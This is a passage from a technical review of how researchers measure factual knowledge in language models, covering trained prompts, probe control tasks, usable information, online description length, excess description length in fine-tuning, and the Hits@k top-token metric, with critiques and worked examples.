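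Even a readable prompt can do this. LAMA's prompt for the same relation is "x has the position of ____", and the mined prompt adds only the word "a" before the gap. That addition raised the share of "bishop" among BERT's answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, although "bishop" is the correct answer in only 27.3 percent of cases.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the facts in LAMA into easy and hard ones. They called a fact easy if the program that used subject names or either of the fully trained control models could predict it, and hard if all three failed. About 31 percent were easy.

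| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's sentences | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written sentences by 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its gain could have come from the training data. OptiPrompt beat them by 34.1 and 8.7 points. Its gain on the hard facts is the study's best evidence that a trained prompt can retrieve facts a hand-written one misses. For example, OptiPrompt correctly answered that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, while the mined prompt gave London and AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen.

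The split between easy and hard facts is imperfect. Hard facts may follow patterns that the three models missed, and BERT may already know many of the easy ones, since it got 41.5 percent of them right with untrained sentences. Accuracy alone cannot show how BERT arrived at any particular answer.

The random network is more useful for comparing models. On a slightly smaller test, OptiPrompt scored 52.7 percent with BERT-large and 50.8 percent with BERT-base. If the larger model were only better at picking up patterns from the training facts, its random version should also have scored higher, but it scored 19.3 percent, against 19.9 percent for the random version of BERT-base. Zhong and colleagues tentatively conclude that BERT-large stores 1 or 2 percent more of LAMA's facts. On the same test, ordinary training, which updated every parameter of BERT-base on the training facts, scored 51.9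 percent, about one point more than OptiPrompt.

### Answers that come from the prompt alone

Hand-written prompts can also lead a model to guess. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a test with the same 41 relations as LAMA but made every answer to a relation equally common. With LAMA's prompts, BERT-large scored 30.4 percent on LAMA and 16.5 percent on the new test, yet it gave much the same answers on both. Its five most frequent answers for a relation made up 58 percent of its answers on LAMA and 52 percent on the new test, where the five most common correct answers covered less than 8 percent of the facts.

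They also removed the subject, leaving prompts such as "____ was born in ____". In more than half of the relations, BERT's distribution of answers without the subject correlated at over 0.6 with its distribution with the subject included. Much of what looks like recall in LAMA may therefore be guessing an answer that fits the sentence. Some of the drop on the balanced test could still come from facts BERT doesn't know, because balancing brings in rarer answers, which BERT probably saw less often in training.

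Cao and colleagues go further and argue that the "better" prompts of earlier studies are simply the ones that fit LAMA's answer frequencies. Their most striking example concerns the cities where people worked. The prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.0 percent and "x was born in y" scored 40.3 percent, although the second asks about something else. More generally, they measured how far the answers a prompt produces without a subject are from LAMA's answers, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Accuracy rose as the divergence fell:

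| Prompts | Accuracy (percent) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's sentences | 30.4 | 12.27 |
| Mined | 39.5 | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.4 | 10.27 |

The argument that better prompts only fit the test's frequencies is too strong, because the divergence also falls when a prompt merely brings out the right kind of answer, which is legitimate. "x is y citizen" scored zero, probably because the sentence calls for a word like "Norwegian" when the gold answer is "Norway". "x returned to y" scored 43.6 percent, and some of that gain must come from getting BERT to name countries at all. OptiPrompt's gain on the hard facts also counts against the argument.

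Another of their experiments separates knowing the type of answer from knowing the fact. When they put ten example facts before each question, none of them with the same answer, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.4 to 36.2 percent. But when they ranked the right answer only against others of its type, such as one city against other cities, the examples moved it up in 33 percent of cases and down in 31 percent. The examples had mostly shown BERT what type of word to produce. The sequences of 50 examples that Wu and colleagues used with newer models may partly do the same.

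### Random labels as a test of probes

Shin and colleagues preferred prompts to probes because a probe adds parameters, which can learn the task from the labels. A year earlier, Hewitt and Liang had proposed a way to measure that risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe takes the vector for a word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. The vectors came from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

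For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew the tag for an adverb, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

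| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network can memorise almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made memorising much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the usual remedy, lowered the network's selectivity slightly, to 4.1. The linear probe is much more selective but still got 71.2 percent of the random tags right.

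An untrained model shows how well a probe can do without learned features, while a control task with random tags shows how well it can do by memorising words, so the two can lead to different conclusions. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6 percent on the real tags, and an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3 percent. By that comparison, the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. On the second layer, the probe was worse at recognising individual words but just as good at tagging them, so it must have relied on something else that ELMo had learned.

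In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to choosing probes by selectivity. They point out that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, and they question penalising memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. They would instead use the most accurate probe available and compare it with the same kind of probe on inputs stripped of some information. Their objection has less force for factual knowledge because, although facts have to be memorised, researchers are trying to find out whether the model or the probe memorised them.

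*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a trained prompt as a probe and got 74.5 percent of the random tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that makes it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The score is probably high because a pretrained model already distinguishes one word from another, which makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn. In that case, some of the success on random labels comes from the model rather than the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning probes for selectivity by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels.

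### Controls and shortcuts in current models

Random labels are harder to use as a control for factual probes. Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur, so a probe that memorises the label for "cat" in training can label it correctly in the test. Statements of fact usually appear only once. If researchers shuffle their labels, even a probe that has memorised the whole training set will score at chance on new statements.

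*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) includes a control of this simpler type. Its probes sort the hidden states of 13 models into three classes that describe the evidence available when a model answers from retrieved documents. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, which is chance for three classes. The shuffled-label result makes it unlikely that the test answers leaked into training, but it does not show which feature of the evidence the probes picked up.

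*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control designed for a particular shortcut. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 50 comparisons, with an average lead in AUC of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. A factual probe could control for common answers in the same way, by shuffling the labels only among candidates that share both a relation and an answer.

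A probe that passes such controls may still be detecting something other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. When the researchers added negation, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They had probably learned whether the subject and object belong together, which would give "Paris is not in France" a high score. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

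A shortcut like this needs so little capacity that a linear probe can follow it with a single direction in the hidden state. The probe could still have high selectivity because it is bad at memorising random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a model genuinely encodes a property. A probe that reads association may often be good enough for ranking answers to a question, but it will fail where a wrong answer is also closely tied to the subject, as Chicago is to Barack Obama when the question is where he was born.

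Testing a probe on a different kind of task can expose such shortcuts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested linear probes this way on seven datasets. How well a probe transferred depended on how similar the tasks were, and the directions that separated correct from incorrect answers were largely unrelated from one task to another. Training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on factual statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries, in tests where the prompt supplied the relevant information.

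## Knowledge measured in bits: usable information and description length

A probe's accuracy depends on both the hidden states and what the probe learned from its labels, and accuracy alone does not show how much each contributed. Some researchers have tried to separate the two with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The most obvious method, measuring how much information the hidden states contain about a property, fails. As Pimentel and colleagues pointed out, a model computes its hidden states from its input, so they cannot contain more information about anything than the input did.

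They meant information in Claude Shannon's sense, also called mutual information. This is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Processing can lose this kind of information but never add to it. BERT almost certainly loses none, because it gives every sentence a different set of vectors, from which an ideal observer could recover the sentence. Its vectors therefore contain as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) observed in *Conditional probing* that the same would be true of a list that gave every sentence its own arbitrary number.

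The problem is worse for facts, because an observer who could apply any function to a text could separate every true statement from every false one. In Shannon's sense, the words "Volvo Buses makes the B58" contain all the information about whether the statement is true. The hidden states of a network with random parameters also contain this information, provided they differ from statement to statement. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a model that knows the fact from one that doesn't.

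Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, on this definition, it makes no sense to look for grammar in hidden states. They called for a definition of how easily a probe can extract information, and their own estimates show why one is needed. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word. But the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of 11 languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits per word lower than for fastText. They attribute the lower estimates to limited training data, which makes it hard for a probe to recover the word from BERT's vectors.

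### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) account for an observer's limits by defining information relative to a fixed set of predictors, called a predictive family, such as all linear probes. They give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, these messages reveal the sender's plans, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from them.

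A predictor gives each possible label a probability. If it gives the right label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 2 bits when it is 0.25 and about 0.15 bits when it is 0.9. The definition compares the lowest average costs that the family can achieve with and without the input:

H(label) = lowest average cost per label for predictors that do not see the input

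H(label | input) = lowest average cost per label for predictors that see it

usable information = H(label) − H(label | input)

Suppose researchers have 1,000 statements, half of them true. Without access to the statements, a predictor can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, so encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose a linear probe that reads a model's hidden states reduces the average code length on new statements to 0.3 bits per label, which corresponds to giving the right label a probability of about 0.81. Encoding 1,000 labels then takes 300 bits, so the probe provides 0.7 bits of usable information per label. The usable information for linear probes could be higher, because training may not have found the best probe.

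Processing can increase usable information. For example, suppose two numbers are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is "yes" when they are equal and "no" otherwise. A linear predictor given both numbers can do no better than chance, so the usable information is zero. If an earlier step multiplies the numbers together, the product is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", so a linear predictor can get every label right. The usable information is now 1 bit, although everything in the product was already in the two numbers.

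This avoids the problem with Shannon information, because the result can now depend on the model's parameters. A linear probe given only which words a statement contains should learn little about whether it is true. If the same kind of probe finds 0.7 bits per label in the hidden states, the model has made most of the information needed to tell true statements from false ones available to a linear probe. The figure still includes any information from shortcuts the probe learned from its labels, such as common answers and names that correlate with truth.

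Xu and colleagues also require every family to include predictors that ignore the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. Usable information is easier to estimate for simpler families. For one kind of linear predictor, they proved an upper limit on the estimation error, and this limit halves when the number of examples quadruples.

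A measure in bits can disagree with a ranking. In the Volvo example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked both right answers above both wrong ones. But if we read its scores as probabilities, encoding the label "correct" takes 3.64 bits for "Volvo" and 1.10 bits for "Volvo Buses". The labels for the two wrong answers add less than 0.1 bits, bringing the total to 4.8 bits, more than the 4 bits needed with random guessing. The probe's scores were too low for this question. If they were too low for most questions, training could correct this by adding a constant, but no constant can correct errors that vary from question to question.

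The same sensitivity can help detect overfitting. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) trained four models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on new examples had fallen only slightly, but usable information was at its lowest for all four, because the models had begun to assign lower probability to the right labels long before they started choosing wrong ones.

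### Single examples and baselines

Usable information is an average over a dataset. To measure single examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues train two copies of a model, one on the inputs and labels and one on the labels with an empty string in place of each input. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the recorded label of a new example:

pointwise information = log₂ P(label | input) − log₂ P(label | empty input)

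The average of this quantity over the dataset is the usable information. Unlike the average, a single value can be negative, which means that the model would have predicted better without the input. For example, "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.5 bits in a dataset that labels it ungrammatical, meaning that the copy that saw the sentence gave this label about one eleventh of the probability that the other copy did. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabeled. In a test of factual knowledge, a strongly negative score could likewise mean that either the model or the grader is wrong about the fact.

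A positive score doesn't show where the information came from. In a widely used dataset of hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use. A model could do well by spotting these words without understanding the sentences, much as BERT could guess a car's manufacturer from its name. The score also depends on the other examples in the dataset. The researchers expect "That was great!" to score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews.

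Researchers often account for shortcuts by subtracting a baseline probe's score from the score of a probe on the hidden state. The baseline probe is given only something simple, such as the word itself. Hewitt and colleagues showed that this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a hidden state encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on the word alone would do better overall, and subtracting its score would make the hidden state appear to add nothing.

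Their method, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes:

conditional information = H(label | baseline) − H(label | baseline and hidden state)

The measure then counts whatever information the hidden state adds to the baseline, and doesn't penalize the hidden state for lacking information the baseline already provides. The table gives their results for the two upper layers of ELMo, in bits per label, with ELMo's word vectors as the baseline.

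| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the gap between the layers halves, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The word vectors already supplied much of the information that layer 2 seemed to have lost. RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, showed the same pattern over its 12 layers. In theory, the conditional figure can never be lower than the other, since a probe can ignore the baseline. The drop from 0.18 to 0.17 for sentiment must therefore be estimation error or rounding, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table mean little.

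Conditional probing also suggests defining hidden knowledge as the usable information that hidden states add to the model's external scores, such as the probability of an answer and P(True). Suppose that labels take 0.5 bits each to encode with the external scores alone, 0.5 bits with the hidden states alone and 0.2 bits with both. Subtracting the second figure from the first would give no hidden knowledge, but the conditional measure would give 0.3 bits per label. A study of how models answer yes-or-no questions, discussed later, also states its definitions in terms of usable information.

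### Description length

Usable information depends on how well the best predictor performs, but not on how many labels it takes to train it. If one probe needs 100 labels and another needs 100,000 to reach the same result, the hidden states used by the first probably make the property easier to extract. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov account for both performance and training effort by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone else.

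They describe two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. Alice sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block. Alice uses her probe to encode the second block, so that each label costs −log₂ of the probability the probe gives it, and Bob decodes it with his. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. Because the probes stay identical, Alice never has to send one. The total is the length of the online code:

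code length = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states, probe trained on blocks 1 to i)

Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. Voita and Titov start with 0.1 percent of the data and roughly double the amount each time.

The table shows the code for 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels and two invented sets of hidden states, A and B. After training on all 1,000 labels, both probes have the same accuracy and encode each new label in an average of 0.3 bits.

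| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Cost per label, A | Cost per label, B | Total cost, A | Total cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 60 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 180 | 300 |
| All | | | | 380 | 630 |

Accuracy and usable information are the same for A and B, but B's code is 250 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly. If Alice and Bob had started with the finished probes, encoding the labels would have taken 300 bits in either case. Voita and Titov attribute the rest of the code, 80 bits for A and 330 for B, to the probe itself.

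They tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word a random tag. The probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits and cover about 950,000 labels.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
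| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, because a word always has the same random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. The code for the random tags was still nearly twice as long, since the probe had to learn them word by word. On the real tags, layers 1 and 2 differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and with another random seed layer 2 was more accurate. Their code lengths were 96,000 and 115,000 bits, and the gap remained large for all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

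They also computed a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's parameters explicitly. Training then favours probes that can be described in few bits, and it removes units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. For layer 1, the final probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The code lengths were 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones, similar to those of the online code.

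Code length also distinguished ELMo from a version with random parameters above the word vectors. In a larger part-of-speech test, a probe on layer 1 scored 97.8 percent with the trained model and 95.7 percent with the random one, but the code for the random version was 53 percent longer.

These tests all concern grammar and meaning in sentences, where the same words and patterns recur. Results should differ for unrelated facts. If a model does not encode who makes the B58, the labels of other statements will not help a probe work it out, and Alice will still need about 1 bit for each label of this kind, however many she sends. If hidden states mark true statements in a consistent way, a probe should find the pattern from a few labels, and the number of bits per label should fall early. A short code would then be good evidence that the model, rather than the probe, supplied the facts. It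 would not rule out shortcuts, because a rule such as "the most common answer is correct" is also quick to learn.

### Elicitation and teaching in fine-tuning

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the online code to the language model itself. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of a task, can elicit an ability or teach it, and as with trained prompts, better scores alone do not show which. They therefore measure how much information the model takes in from the examples. In their version Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a language model and update them after every label or batch:

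excess description length = cost of sending n training labels − n × average cost of a new label after training

In the example above, this gives 80 bits for A and 330 for B. Training can pass over the same labels several times, but only the first pass counts towards the number of bits needed to send them. A researcher can calculate both terms from ordinary training records and a test set.

Excess description length measures only learning that helps a model predict new examples, so under ideal assumptions its expected value is zero when labels are assigned at random. A random yes-or-no label takes 1 bit to encode before training, and a new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, however many old labels the model has memorised. The value can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse on new examples.

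Donoway and colleagues explain why elicitation should need little information by pointing out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model may be able to give all three and need only one example to show which is wanted. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and the label in a single example fits only one of them. The model gave that label a probability of one in eight, so encoding the label takes 3 bits, and afterwards the model can apply the right rule every time.

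Mutual information is an average and cannot exceed the label's own uncertainty, so they are wrong to state that a label with little uncertainty can share many bits of mutual information with the rule. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" provides 3 bits, but it comes up one time in eight, and the average over both labels is 0.54 bits. Their conclusion about elicitation still holds, since even 1 bit can greatly improve a model's score if it selects an ability the model already has.

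For teaching, Donoway and colleagues use a model in which a task consists of K separate concepts. Each example shows one concept at random, and the learner saves Δ bits on every later example of a concept it has seen. The expected excess description length per example is

(KΔ ÷ n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, this is 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. It rises at first because the early examples help with few of the new examples, and falls later because most examples repeat concepts the learner has already seen.

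Donoway and colleagues propose that this rise distinguishes teaching from elicitation, in which the figure per example should fall from the start and the total should be small relative to the improvement. They report that this pattern held for arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model called TinyStories. Shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero.

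Their most convincing test changed what a model knew beforehand. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, then fine-tuned it on a task that needed the skill. Learning the skill first changed the task's pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information it required by a factor of about 10 to 100. The result shows that the earlier learning caused the change, which comparing different tasks could not have shown.

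A falling curve is weaker evidence when researchers do not know what the model knew beforehand. In the example with 100 concepts, researchers who started at 200 examples would see only the fall from 0.30 to 0.10 bits and might mistake teaching for elicitation. Learning the format of the answers can also produce an early fall, because a model needs few examples to learn a phrase like "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

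They also report that training only a small number of added parameters works less well than full fine-tuning when the model must learn too much information per trained parameter. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. They link this to how much the parameters can store. But if a parameter can store 1 bit in teaching, storage alone can't explain a limit of 0.1 bits in elicitation, and they acknowledge that the theoretical basis for these limits is unresolved.

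*Bits That Count* (2026) extends the experiments to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of what a model could do.

The earlier *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway and others, 2025) limited the number of trained parameters instead. The researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 20 to 80 percent, for example, closing half the gap would mean reaching 50 percent. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50 percent of the gap, and training thousands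 to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. For different tasks and models, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

The result for 100 parameters is the stronger evidence of elicitation. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store only 3,200 bits, too few for much new knowledge. Ten thousand parameters could store 320,000 bits, which leaves more room to teach the model new facts. OptiPrompt falls in between, since Zhong and colleagues trained five vectors for BERT per relation, a total of 3,840 numbers. With either 100 or 10,000 parameters, some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the answers.

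Excess description length can also miss isolated facts that a model learns, which makes it a weaker test of factual knowledge, because it counts only what helps with new examples. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model 1,000 birthplaces and the test asks about other people. The model has learned a lot, but hardly any of it helps with the test, so the measure stays near zero. To detect the new facts, the test would have to ask about the same people in different words.

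The measure can also count a shortcut as stored knowledge. In LAMA's questions about continents, a few examples could teach a model to answer "Antarctica" every time. Performance would rise sharply with very little information, as it does in elicitation, but the model would not have retrieved any facts. Donoway and colleagues accept that the measure cannot distinguish understanding from pattern matching or memorisation. It would need to be combined with controls like those Zhong and colleagues used for trained prompts.

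### How much the choice of predictors matters

All of these measures depend on which predictors, or which training methods, a researcher allows. In the example with two numbers, the usable information is zero for linear predictors and 1 bit for a small neural network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains more generally that a representation can contain a lot of information in total but little that a particular predictor can use. With the same hidden states and labels, one team could therefore report that a model has no hidden knowledge and another that it has plenty.

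Allowing more powerful predictors does not solve the problem. Suppose the family included a second language model that took the statements as input. It could label many of them correctly from facts in its own parameters. The bare text would then contain a lot of usable information, but that amount would measure the knowledge stored in the second model.

Pointwise scores depend on the choice of model more for some tasks than for others. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared these scores across models. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between models was above 0.80, so examples that were easy for one model were usually easy for the others. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.65 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Scores for single facts could depend on the choice of probe to a similar extent.

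Description length appears to be less sensitive to the choice of probe. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of their probe on ELMo's word vectors. In eight of them, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. However, all ten were neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, which is a narrow range. Hewitt and colleagues note that description length also requires researchers to choose a family. For excess description length, they must also fix the training method, since a different learning rate can change the result for the same model and data.

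Researchers usually reply that the dependence is at least explicit. Xu and colleagues call this "a feature instead of a bug", and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative". Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. Accuracy also depends on the probe, although reports of accuracy often give this little attention.

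This reply works well when researchers use the same family throughout to compare two layers, or a trained model with an untrained one. It works less well when they want to know whether a model knows a fact, because they then need a reason to prefer one family. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge one possible reason, which is that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later stages of processing can easily use. This favours linear probes for hidden knowledge, but a model could still have knowledge that it uses in a more complicated way.

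Researchers can also report results for several families of probes, from simple to complex. If a linear probe extracts 0.70 bits per label and a neural probe extracts 0.72, the choice between them hardly matters. If the figures are 0.05 and 0.70, the neural probe may have extracted information that the linear probe could not, or it may have learned the task from its training labels. Comparing the code lengths for small training sets, or applying the neural probe to an untrained model, would help distinguish these explanations.

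## Counting a fact as known if it appears among the top k tokens

Probes, trained prompts and fine-tuning all need labeled examples, which can supply some of the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, avoided this by training nothing. They looked at the tokens a model scores most highly when it answers a question, and counted the fact as stored if the right answer was among the top k, whatever the model went on to write:

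Hits@k = questions with a match among the k highest-scoring tokens ÷ all questions

At k = 1, only the top token counts, and a larger k cannot lower the score. The measure's name resembles pass@k, where k is the number of sampled answers rather than tokens.

Tao and colleagues tested nine models. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2 percent at k = 1 and 57.9 percent at k = 5. For the most popular subjects, it reached 90.5 percent at k = 100, and Llama-3-70B reached 92.1 percent. Yet the models correctly answered only 9.8 and 11.2 percent of the questions about these subjects, respectively. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models had stored about nine in ten of the facts but could produce only about one in ten. The researchers conclude that models hold far more factual knowledge than ordinary accuracy suggests, but the size of the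 gap depends on what counts as a match.

The questions come from a benchmark introduced in *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They were generated from templates, and each asks for one attribute of an entity, such as who wrote a book. Tao and colleagues used the parts based on DBpedia (9,132 questions in the original benchmark), the film database IMDb (3,093) and the book site Goodreads (3,000). Sun and colleagues ranked the entities by popularity and split them into three groups (head, torso and tail), each with a third of the total popularity. Because popularity is uneven, the head contains 1.3 percent of DBpedia's entities, while the tail contains 82.9 percent. The benchmark has equal numbers of questions about each group.

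### The three-character rule

Many answers are longer than one token, so Hits@k needs a rule for when a token counts as part of an answer. Tao and colleagues count a token if it shares three consecutive characters with the gold answer.

One IMDb question asks for the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on the film *John Carter*, and the gold answer is "Visual effects". The table applies the rule to an invented list of top tokens.

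| Rank | Token | Match with "Visual effects"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsure | no |
| 2 | Actor | no |
| 3 | Director | yes ("ect") |
| 4 | Visual | yes |
| 5 | Producer | no |

The fact counts as known from k = 3 because "Director", a wrong answer, shares three letters with "effects". It would still count as known at k = 5 if "Visual" were missing from the list.

This can easily happen with names. Another question in the benchmark asks who wrote a 1996 book called *Choke*, and the token "Martin" would match the right answer, Stuart Woods. A third asks for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, which is Churchill College, Cambridge. GPT-4 wrongly answered "Balliol College", but the tokens "College", "hill" and "bridge" all match the right answer. When a question has several valid answers, Sun and colleagues list all of them, which gives the rule more text to match.

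The rule can also miss right answers. It would not match "America" with "United States", because the two have no three letters in a row in common. If a tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", the first token is too short to match, even though it correctly begins the word. The result therefore depends on how the answer is written, although Tao and colleagues describe Hits@k as "independent of answer surface form".

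The paper's own results suggest that many matches do not come with correct answers. Under greedy decoding a model writes its top token, so a match at k = 1 does not show hidden knowledge. Llama-3-8B scored 17.2 percent at k = 1 on DBpedia, but its accuracy was 9.8 percent on the head, 7.3 on the torso and 5.1 on the tail. If both tests used greedy decoding and the same prompt, at least 7 of the 17 points came from questions marked wrong. In some of these cases the model may have begun the right answer and finished it incorrectly, or a strict grader may have rejected a good answer. Others were probably accidental matches like "Director".

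### How far chance could raise the score

Even a low rate of accidental matches adds up over 100 tokens. If each token matches with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of at least one match is

1 − (1 − q)^k

The table shows the result for two invented rates, in percent.

| Accidental matches per token | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 63.4 |
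| 3 | 3.0 | 14.1 | 26.3 | 95.2 |

This is only an illustration, because the top tokens aren't random. Many are variants of the same word, so their matches overlap, which lowers the total. But they also tend to be answers of the right type, such as professions or first names, which probably share letters with the gold answer more often than unrelated tokens do.

The calculation still shows that Llama-3-8B's score at k = 100 is much harder to interpret than its score at k = 5. If about 2.3 percent of tokens matched by accident, a model that knew none of the facts would reach the same 90.5 percent at k = 100. At k = 5 it would reach only 11 percent, while Llama-3-8B scored 57.9 percent. Reaching 57.9 percent by accident would require about 16 percent of tokens to match, which seems high for an average over questions as varied as DBpedia's. Some of the score at k = 5 therefore probably reflects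 stored facts, or at least good guesses about common answers.

A model that has learned only that birthplace questions are answered with place names will already rank place names above nearly everything else. A token in Llama 3's top 100 outranks more than 99.9 percent of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but the model can rule out most of those tokens without knowing where the person was born.

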